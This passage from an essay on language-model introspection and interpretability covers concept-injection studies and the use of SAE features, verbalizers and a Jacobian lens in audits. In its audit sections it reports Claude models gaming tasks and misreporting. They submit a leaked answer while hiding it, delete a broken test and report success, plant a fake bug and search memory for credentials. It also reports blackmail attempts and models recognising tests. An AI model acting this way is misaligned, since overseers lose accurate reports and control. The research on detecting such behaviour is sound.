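The successful trials are good evidence for the first three criteria. Opus 4.1 often reported a thought at the start of its reply, before it had written anything from which it could infer the injection. Lindsey didn't test the fourth criterion directly. He argues that injecting "bread" might make a model say "bread", but the model must also compute something about its activations, such as whether they fit the context, to say that it has noticed something. A monitor feature would represent the result of that computation.

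The controls rule out some simpler explanations. According to the web version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the production models had no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same vectors before unrelated questions whose answer was "no" didn't increase the number of "yes" answers. Opus 4.1 detected no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual strength, and then it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

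An injection might still work by making the model misread its prompt. To check this, Lindsey injected the concept of a word over the tokens of an unrelated sentence and asked Claude models either to repeat the sentence or to say what word they were thinking about. All the models did both tasks better than chance, so the injected concept doesn't simply overwrite the text.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is relevant to "refusal underway". He wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. If he injected "bread" into the activations before that word, Claude became more likely to claim that it had meant it, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting it after the word did not have a similar effect. Claude therefore seems to use its earlier activations as a record of what it was about to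 say, which is how Millikan thinks human intentions work.

The same method could test a refusal feature. A researcher would write a refusal into the reply to a harmless request, steer with the feature at the tokens before the refusal, and ask the model whether it had meant to refuse. Since the researcher would supply the refusal with or without steering, the feature's ability to cause refusals wouldn't confound the result.

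### How an injection reaches the answer

The most detailed study of the mechanism, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B, an open model. Gemma reported an injection in 38.2% of trials on average and never reported one when there was none. Detection rates varied by concept, from 0% for "silk" to 100% for "garlic".

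The researchers replaced the output of each later component with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the feed-forward part of layer 45, which processes each token separately, had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. To see which features were responsible, they used transcoders rather than SAEs, as Anthropic did in its work on Claude's default refusal.

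They looked first for features that favour the answer "No". For each feature they computed

$$g_i = a_i\, d_i \cdot (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}),$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's activation, $d_i$ is its direction, and the $u$ terms are the unembedding vectors for the two answers. The 200 features with the most negative scores were their candidate *gates*. The top-ranked gate, feature 9959 at layer 45, is most active when there is no injection. It weakens as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the concept's vector or subtract it.

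A second group, the *evidence carriers*, contains hundreds of thousands of features, concentrated in the layers just after the injection. They become more active as the injection gets stronger, and their directions tend to suppress the gates. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds when the researchers inject "granite". Others respond to interjections and informal transitions in text. On this account, an injection activates carriers, which suppress the gates, so Gemma no longer answers "No" by default.

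The researchers tested each step by intervening on the features. In this study, ablation means resetting a feature to its value in a run without an injection, which for a gate means turning it back up. Patching means copying a feature's value from an injected run into one without an injection.

| Intervention | Effect on detection |
|---|---|
| Reset up to 200 gates during an injection | Falls from 39.5% to 10.1% |
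| Copy the gates' values into a run without an injection | Rises to 25.1% at most |
| Reset about 441,000 carriers during an injection | Falls from 38.6% to 13.8% |
| Copy the carriers' values into a run without an injection | Rises to about 10.5% |

The gates are therefore necessary for most detections and can produce some on their own. To test the link between the carriers and the gates, the researchers reset the carriers, and the top gate's activation roughly doubled. When they reset features that they expected to have little influence on that gate, its activation barely changed.

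Resetting the gates had less effect on Gemma's ability to name the concept. When its reply was prefilled with a claim to have noticed a thought, Gemma named the right concept 57.7% of the time with the gates intact and 46.2% with them reset. The gates mostly control whether Gemma reports an injection, and have less to do with its access to the concept.

### Names that come from interventions

Macar and colleagues named the features "gates" and "evidence carriers" after their roles in this circuit. They also had Claude Opus 4.5 label some of the same features from their top-activating examples. It labelled the top gate as tokens preceding emphatic "no" responses, and the examples include people who can't say no and an FAQ about watermarks on photos. Another gate's label is about idioms such as "look no further". A reader would not guess from these labels that the features affect whether Gemma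 reports an injected thought.

During an injection, resetting the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference, and copying their values into other runs produced almost no detections. A list of promoted tokens could therefore also have misled researchers, because it makes these features look as if they announce a detection.

The functional names are better supported than ordinary labels, but they describe the features' roles without settling what the features represent. A gate can be described as a command because it makes "No" more likely. A carrier for geological terms represents geology, or language about it. The whole circuit responds to a change in Gemma's activations, but none of its known parts needs to represent that they have changed. A model may therefore be able to monitor itself to some extent without any single feature that deserves a self-referential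 label.

Theories that derive content from function give another reason for caution. Gemma was presumably never trained on injected concepts, so training can't have selected the gates for detecting them. The gates may instead function to produce a "no" to questions about strange experiences, or to questions in general. To test this, a researcher could ask Gemma whether the Earth is flat, with and without an injection. If the injection suppresses the gates there too, they probably promote "no" answers in general.

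Later training seems to matter for this mechanism. The base version of Gemma reported detecting a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected, and its top gate responded much less to injections. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with public checkpoints from each stage of training. It distinguished injections from controls only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

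### Detection without refusal

Chat models often learn to deny having thoughts, so a model might detect an injection and still answer "no". To test this, Macar and colleagues ablated refusal directions in Gemma. At injection strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which Gemma also named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. With equal numbers of injection and control trials, a "yes" would still be right about 90% of the time.

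Ablating the refusal directions improved detection in all five models tested, including Gemma. Ablating random directions of matched size usually gave no improvement, so the effect is fairly specific to the refusal directions. The gates still responded to injections in the altered Gemma, which suggests they are separate from the refusal mechanism. A model's denial that it notices anything is therefore weak evidence that it has no internal signal.

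The ability also looks narrow. Adding a single trained vector to Gemma's activations raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts without adding false positives. But the same vector made Gemma worse at recognising replies that somebody else had written for it, and it caught 16.1% of them instead of 36.3%. A vector that improved self-monitoring in general should have helped with both tasks, but this one seems mainly to make Gemma's answers shorter and more assertive.

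### Whether models know what was injected

A model that detects an injected concept may still fail to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in at most 53.9% of coherent trials (at layer 30) and named the right concept in at most 13.9% (at layer 70). Llama's rates both peaked at layer 30, at 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials.

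The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and about three-quarters of those guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". When Lederman and Mahowald excluded "apple", Qwen's remaining wrong guesses were still more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models could partly read the content, one would expect their errors to be closer to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

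Three further results suggest that noticing and naming are separate:

- Putting the injected word into the model's earlier reply improved naming more than it improved detection.
- In Qwen, stopping the injection before the answer began had little effect on detection, but at later layers Qwen then mentioned the concept much less often.
- Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones usually came later, as if the injection needed time to push the word out.

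On this view, models detect that something is unusual, and the injection itself later causes them to output the right word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to an account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people make up explanations for mental processes they can't observe.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more sensitivity to content. They injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking about it, so any effect had to come from the stored results for those earlier tokens, which later tokens attend to. With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might introspect, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

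They then asked the model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, and the researchers recovered 1.66 bits with the most favourable prompt, enough to narrow nine options to roughly three. "Programming" was identified almost every time, while "cats" and "bread" never were. The researchers took these results from a layer near the end of the network, using the unembedding to convert its activations into answers, and the signal weakens before the model's actual output.

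The two findings can be reconciled. Information about "death" can survive in the stored activations and help the model select "death" from a list, without the model detecting that it had a thought about death. Lederman and Mahowald make this objection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't rule it out. They also note that the model identified concepts best with a prompt that left detection at chance. Across their 24 prompts, however, detection and identification tended to improve together in this model, though the trend was not significant in two larger ones.

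Lederman and Mahowald's result fits a feature about the model's own state better than the other result does, though only a crude one. A signal that responds to many unrelated concepts can't represent any one of them, so it may well represent something about the processing, such as a poor fit with the context. By Shea's standard, it would be a metarepresentation only if its correctness depended on what the activations represent, not just on how unusual they are. A signal that identifies "death" may just represent death. The best evidence for a self-directed reading would be a signal that combined both kinds of information by representing *a thought about death* as something the model was having.

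### Disruption instead of detection

*Introspection or entropy?*, a LessWrong post, describes injecting one concept, such as "masquerades", into a model while asking about another, such as "oceans". None of the 14 open models tested was significantly more inclined to say "yes" when the question named the injected concept than when it named a different one.

The post's explanation is that an injection makes a model less certain of everything. A model that is sure the answer is "no" would then move towards "yes", whatever the question. Averaged over the 14 models, injections moved the question about injected thoughts no more than they moved questions such as "Is the Earth flat?", though individual models differed widely in both directions. When the correct answer was "yes", as with "Is the Earth round?", several models moved towards "no", as expected if injections reduce certainty.

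The post measures these shifts in logits because probabilities can hide them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that the probability of "yes" shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with clear answers. But a rise from 0.005% to 0.2% is a gain of about 3.7 logits, close to the 4.4 logits gained in going from 0.8% to 39.9%, so their factual controls are weaker evidence than they appear.

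Other evidence limits how much disruption can explain:

- **Noise of equal size.** Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the same question about injected thoughts after adding random noise as large as the concept vectors, and "yes" hardly moved. The question is the same in both cases, so the problem with probabilities doesn't arise.
- **Ordinary questions.** In the middle layers of their two models, Lederman and Mahowald found that injections made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no", even on trials where the model went on to deny noticing anything. On ordinary questions with the answer "no", injections made "yes" relatively less likely.
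- **Near-certain detection.** Uncertainty alone should leave "yes" no more likely than "no". Gemma detected 55 of the 500 concepts in at least 90% of trials.

A member of the *Latent Introspection* team also objected in the post's comments that the injection was still active while the models answered, which adds noise and makes the models more likely to say the concept's name.

Disruption still seems to explain part of the effect. At one setting where Qwen3-235B was good at detecting injections, it also claimed in 29% of coherent trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its rate of reporting injected thoughts, but a researcher who tested only the question about thoughts would have overestimated the effect.

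### Tampering with the prompt

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) criticises two kinds of experiment. In one, called "biofeedback", researchers use the model's activations to assign a label to each sentence, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. The correct label depends on the model's internal state, so success looks like introspection.

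Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could often predict these labels from the initial word vectors, before the model had processed the text. The classifiers did about as well as the model, so a model can pass the original test from the input alone. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models' performance fell close to that of always guessing the most common label.

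Concept injection isn't open to the same criticism, because the input is identical with and without the injection. But Singh and colleagues argue that models may be detecting anything unusual. They added a third condition that left the activations unchanged and put statements such as "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt. When Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injection" or "nothing", they reported injections in this condition too. When they could also answer that somebody had manipulated the text, neither model reliably distinguished injected activations from altered text.

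This experiment complements the fixed-text test by changing the text without directly changing the activations. It shows that "detects injected thoughts" would be too specific a label for whatever signal these models use. The signal may still reflect more than the text, because telling a model that it is obsessed with volcanoes presumably also makes volcanoes unusually prominent in its activations. A monitor of the model's state should respond to both the injection and the prompt. The models' failure suggests that they can't identify where the anomaly came from.

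Singh and colleagues also raise an objection that better controls wouldn't answer. A model that classifies the sentiment of a review reads its own activations too, and that isn't usually called introspection. They reserve the term "introspection" for a second-order process, one that takes another of the system's computations as its input. In their view, the circuit in Gemma could just as well be detecting anomalies through a first-order process.

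Lindsey warns that injection puts a model in a situation unlike any it meets in training or deployment, so it is also unclear how far these results apply to ordinary use. A feature that responds to injection might not respond when the model reaches a similar state by itself. Fine-tuning copies of a model on different facts, as in the Mirela Dobrin example, would produce more natural differences. Claude's habit of disowning words that someone else has put in its reply is also more natural evidence, because it needs no injection.

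### Features that already have labels

The experiments above injected vectors for ordinary words or looked for features that respond to them. None of them started with a feature labelled "known" or "self" and tested its label. The list of 821 concepts includes "identity", but that vector comes from a prompt about the word, so it is no more about the model itself than GPT-2's feature for "self" and "selves".

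*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) comes closer to testing labelled features. It uses SAE features with automatically generated labels and asks the model to report whether a feature is active or inactive. If the activations are unaltered, the model could infer the answer from the text, as in the biofeedback experiments. For example, a coffee feature is probably active if the text mentions coffee. Changing the feature directly avoids this problem but creates another, causal bypass, in which the intervention produces the correct report by a route that doesn't go through the state the report describes.

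Ferrando and colleagues had already run an experiment similar to concept injection when they steered Gemma with a "known" feature and asked whether it was sure it knew a certain player. Injecting "bread" makes it true that a representation of bread is present, but steering with a "known" feature doesn't give the model any facts about the player. If the model then claims to know him, the claim is false, and the kind of mistake it makes is a clue to what the feature represents. A researcher could ask "Is Wilson Brown famous?" and "Can you tell me where Wilson Brown was born?" If steering changed the second answer much more than the first, and steering with random features at equal strength didn't, that would suggest the feature represents knowledge rather than fame.

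For a "self" feature, the researcher could adapt the internet access test by telling the model that another assistant has no internet access and adding the feature's direction on the tokens that name that assistant. It would show that later layers use the feature as a sign that the information applies to this model if the model then declined to look something up on the grounds that it had no access, while the same steering on a sentence about a human librarian had no such effect.

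## Feature readings in audits of deployed models

Laboratories that examine a model before releasing it rarely know what it ought to report, unlike researchers who inject a concept. They study the model's behaviour in tests and training, and use features to look for things it didn't write down. Anthropic publishes such findings in its system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of each new model. In some cards from 2025 and 2026, it concludes that a model recognised a test or knew that it was breaking a rule.

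### Features read as recognising a test

Laboratories often test models with honeypots, staged scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence. If the model recognises that a scenario is staged, its good behaviour there may be a poor guide to what it would do elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a search for features that became more active on honeypots during training. The researchers picked out four, labelled "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that these features were active on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail.

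The four labels describe text, and none of them refers to the model or a test. Anthropic's researchers added the interpretation that the features are part of the model's "evaluation awareness". The emails were fake, so a feature for fake content should be active on them whether or not Claude represents itself as being tested.

Anthropic then steered against these four features, six more with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream", and four directions derived from contrasting prompts.

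| Test | Unsteered replies that call it a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9% |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random SAE features at equal strength on the honeypots. These reduced talk of testing by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions. The control is a good match for the SAE features but a weaker one for the directions from contrasting prompts, which varied in size.

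The effect is therefore fairly specific, but the world-directed reading predicts it too. If a feature represents the emails as fake, steering against it should make Claude treat them as real, stop calling the scenario a test and sometimes act on the temptation. Anthropic adds that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning, or that the directions may mix recognition of tests with ethical behaviour. In one transcript, with "Fake or suspicious content" suppressed, Claude trained a model on data marked "do not use" while writing that this broke the rules. Since it hadn't overlooked the rule, perhaps the steering had made it less wary in general.

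Anthropic also collected 1,000 unsteered responses to the honeypots from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features only weakly predicted which ones were misaligned.

### Features read as guilt and concealment

For the Claude Mythos Preview system card (2026), Anthropic monitored SAE features during training. It used contrasting texts to find features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, then flagged transcripts on which a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile for a calibration set. Each feature should therefore flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts. If researchers monitored 50 features that varied independently, about 39% of ordinary transcripts ($1 - 0.99^{50}$) would trigger at least one flag.

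A pipeline built on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character brought it up. The features were evidently active in those cases too. An active "strategic manipulation" feature therefore doesn't distinguish manipulation by Claude from manipulation in a novel, and the audit relies on the filter to do so.

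In one of the remaining transcripts, Claude was supposed to delete files, but a bug had left it without the tool to do so. Claude decided to empty the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model represented its workaround as morally wrong. But the feature may represent the topic of wrongdoing rather than the model's judgement of its own action, and it may have become active only because getting around a missing permission resembles wrongdoing.

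In another transcript, from an earlier version of the model, Claude had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, but once it had seen the answer, features for cheating and for possessing privileged information became strongly active. As Claude submitted the leaked figure, with the confidence interval widened to look "tight but not implausibly tight", features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active.

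The timing supports Anthropic's view that the search was an accident. It is weaker evidence of an internal record of concealment, because Claude was writing out its plan to avoid suspicion, and a feature for that topic would activate on those words.

In one session, Claude lacked credentials and searched a running program's memory for them. Steering against a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" made it pursue the task by ordinary means. Steering with the feature also reduced the searching, because Claude now called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering made the misbehaviour more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

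Anthropic concludes that such features encode both a forbidden action and a negative view of it. This would make them candidates for what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe a situation and direct behavior. But the descriptive part is about the code, which is risky whoever runs it, and not about the model. An auditor who sees such a feature active also can't tell whether it is encouraging the action or inhibiting it.

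Later cards draw similar conclusions. Anthropic writes that its analyses indicate Claude Mythos 5 is aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they are transgressive. It also writes that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, with modest effects on behaviour so far. The claim about Sonnet 5 is easier to support because it requires only that the activations carry the information, whereas the claim about Mythos 5 requires the model to represent an action as both transgressive and its own.

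### Descriptions in full sentences

A list of active features doesn't show how the concepts fit together, so Anthropic also uses an *activation verbalizer*, a language model that receives the activation at one token and describes it in words. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an earlier version of the same model to do this. A *natural language autoencoder* also describes activations in words, and its training resembles an SAE's. It turns an activation into text, which takes the place of the SAE's features, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that text.

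In the case of the leaked answer, the verbalizer produced the sentence "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth". This is much more specific than a feature label, but the verbalizer may have added the first person itself. A natural language autoencoder has a similar weakness, because its training rewards distinguishing Claude's own aim from the topic of its text only if doing so helps to reconstruct the activation.

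Anthropic warns that verbalizers can produce false details, and puts more trust in concepts that appear in their outputs consistently across several tokens. This repetition guards against random errors but is less useful against systematic ones, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information.

Features and the verbalizer can also support different readings of the same behaviour. In one case, a safety filter stopped Claude from writing a dangerous permission into a script, so Claude planned to leave a gap where the user could add it. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that Claude considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic reconciles the two readings by interpreting the features as a sign that Claude was representing the act of bypassing a check, but not judging it to be wrong.

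In another task, Claude deleted a test file that its changes had broken, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. A feature for "self-aware rule breaking" was active. Only the verbalizer indicated, on about 10% of the tokens, that Claude was reasoning about a grader. Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspects that its SAE was too small to have the relevant feature. However, the prompt told Claude how it would earn its reward, so the idea of a grader could have come from the text. Anthropic didn't test whether this apparent reasoning affected what Claude did.

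Anthropic also used the verbalizer to estimate how often Mythos Preview recognises a test. The verbalizer showed signs of recognition, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of turns in automated audits, but in only seven of about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions. But audits look more artificial than real coding work, so a tool that described only the text would show a difference too. A separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

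### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, a readout that needs no labeller. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

1. Calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would change the final layer, both at that token and at every later token $t'$. The matrix of these effects is called a Jacobian.
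2. Average the matrices over many tokens and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

3. Multiply an activation by $J_\ell$, normalise the result, apply the unembedding and rank the tokens by score.

As a toy example, suppose an activation is $(2, 1)$, the later layers swap its two numbers on average, and the unembedding scores "real" by the first number and "fake" by the second. Applying the unembedding directly, as is done for Neuronpedia's lists of promoted tokens, would put "real" ahead, 2 to 1. The lens first applies the average effect of the later layers, which turns the activation into $(1, 2)$ and puts "fake" ahead.

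By definition, then, the model might say these words, but it isn't necessarily about to. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top word at a range of layers, and only the last few layers switched to the next piece of the word being copied.

### "Fake", "BUT" and "damn"

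In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented results saying that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Within these results, the top words in the lens included "fake", "fraud", "injection" and "poison". Claude's reply ignored the results and reported made-up research progress. The word "fake" most likely reflects a correct judgement that the search results were false. Claude's own answer was also false, but "fake" had appeared before Claude wrote it.

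The word "fake" also appeared in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Claude had failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant one. "Panic" appeared in the lens when Claude changed its plan, and "fake" appeared when it wrote the verb "add", before its text contained any word about deception. This "fake" seems to describe the bug Claude was about to write, but the word alone doesn't show whether the model represents the bug as fake or itself as faking.

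A better-controlled experiment used choices without an agreed answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. Gurnee and colleagues identified which option Sonnet 4.5 preferred, then started its reply with the other one. The word "BUT", in capitals, became prominent in the lens, much more than in the base model reading the same text. It was also more prominent than after factual errors or choices implausible for some other person. In 88% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 went on to argue for the option it had not preferred, so the word didn't simply predict an objection.

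This is fairly good evidence that the signal depends on the model's own preferences, but it might still reflect only a judgement that the chosen option is the worse one. To test this, a researcher could present the same choice as the answer of another assistant with different values. If "BUT" disappeared, that would favour the interpretation that it reflects a conflict with Claude's own preferences.

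"Damn" seems to be the most direct comment on the model's own performance. Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The model copied the sentence perfectly, but the concept still appeared in the lens in nearly every trial.

| In the lens when told not to think of the concept | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
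| "Damn" | 30% | 82% |
| Words beginning with "fail" | 17% | 93% |

Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. The upcoming output can't explain this, since the copied sentence was the same in every condition, but the instruction might. "Damn" may be a reaction to being told not to think of something rather than to the failure, and suppression almost always failed, so there were hardly any successes to compare. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the failure causes the word. This could be tested by ablating the bridge's direction, so that the suppression succeeds, and checking whether "damn" goes away.

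### Assessments by outside experts

Anthropic published three invited commentaries on the work as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, expects the lens to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses and to give many false positives. The finding about the search results impressed him because he would not have guessed that Claude took them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through the text it reads.

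Nanda is less convinced by an experiment on blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions of 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "scenario" and "testing". The share of responses in which Sonnet 4.5 called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda suspects that the ablation may partly work by stopping the model from *saying* these words, which then changes the rest of its reasoning. The published comparison is with unablated runs, so it can't rule out this explanation.

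Nanda's team also tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced several core findings, though not those on poetry and arithmetic. When the model processed ambiguous sentences, they found Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Steering against these tokens made the model worse at tasks such as recognising puns. The tokens might represent the sentence's ambiguity or the model's own attempt to interpret the sentence, and the preliminary results don't show which.

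The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that information becomes conscious when a "global workspace" makes it available throughout the brain. They regard some of the lens readings, including those in which Claude appears to detect a test of its ethics, as preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They also ask for tests of whether the lens directions encode the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge. These are good properties to test because researchers can check the results. Readings such as "fake" on false search results are weaker evidence of self-monitoring, since a model can detect deception in a text without monitoring itself.

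Butlin and colleagues, three researchers at Eleos AI Research and one at Rethink Priorities, question how well directions based on tokens match the model's own concepts. A model might have separate concepts for dogs in general, a dog that does something, and a dog that something happens to, but the lens would show only "dog" for all three. Self-referential readings have the same problem, because "fake" could mean either "I am faking this" or "somebody has faked this". Gurnee and colleagues likewise describe their readout as a collection of concepts, without the connections between them.

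To compare tools, they gave an automated auditor eighteen claims about what Claude had represented in six transcripts. On four of the transcripts, the auditor did about as well with the lens as with a natural language autoencoder. It did much worse with the lens on another, which tested whether Claude registered that it had achieved a hidden goal. There, the lens produced only "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". However, the accepted answers came from an earlier study that used the autoencoder, so the comparison can't show which tool is more accurate.

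### Evidence from a single transcript

A single transcript can show that an activation carried a concept before the model wrote about it, or even though the model never did. For example, the reading "fake" on the search results is evidence that Claude did not take them at face value, even if we don't know how often this happens. A transcript can also suggest a motive nobody had considered. But auditors usually choose a transcript because it looks striking, and pick only a few of the many available readings.

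The error rate has to come from controlled experiments. If all seven flags in Anthropic's coding sessions were mistakes, the same rate would produce about 2,600 false flags in a million turns. The lens has a similar problem. When Gurnee and colleagues used it to score test awareness from the words "fictional" and "simulation", six of sixteen evaluations did not score above ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

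Auditors also have to test whose action a feature concerns. They could show Claude the transcript in which it widened its confidence interval, present it as a log of another model's work, and ask Claude to summarise it. If the features for avoiding suspicion were equally active on the same words, they would be tracking concealment in the text. If they were much less active, auditors would have a reason to look for a connection with Claude's own conduct, and could then steer with the features and compare the effect with that of a matched control.
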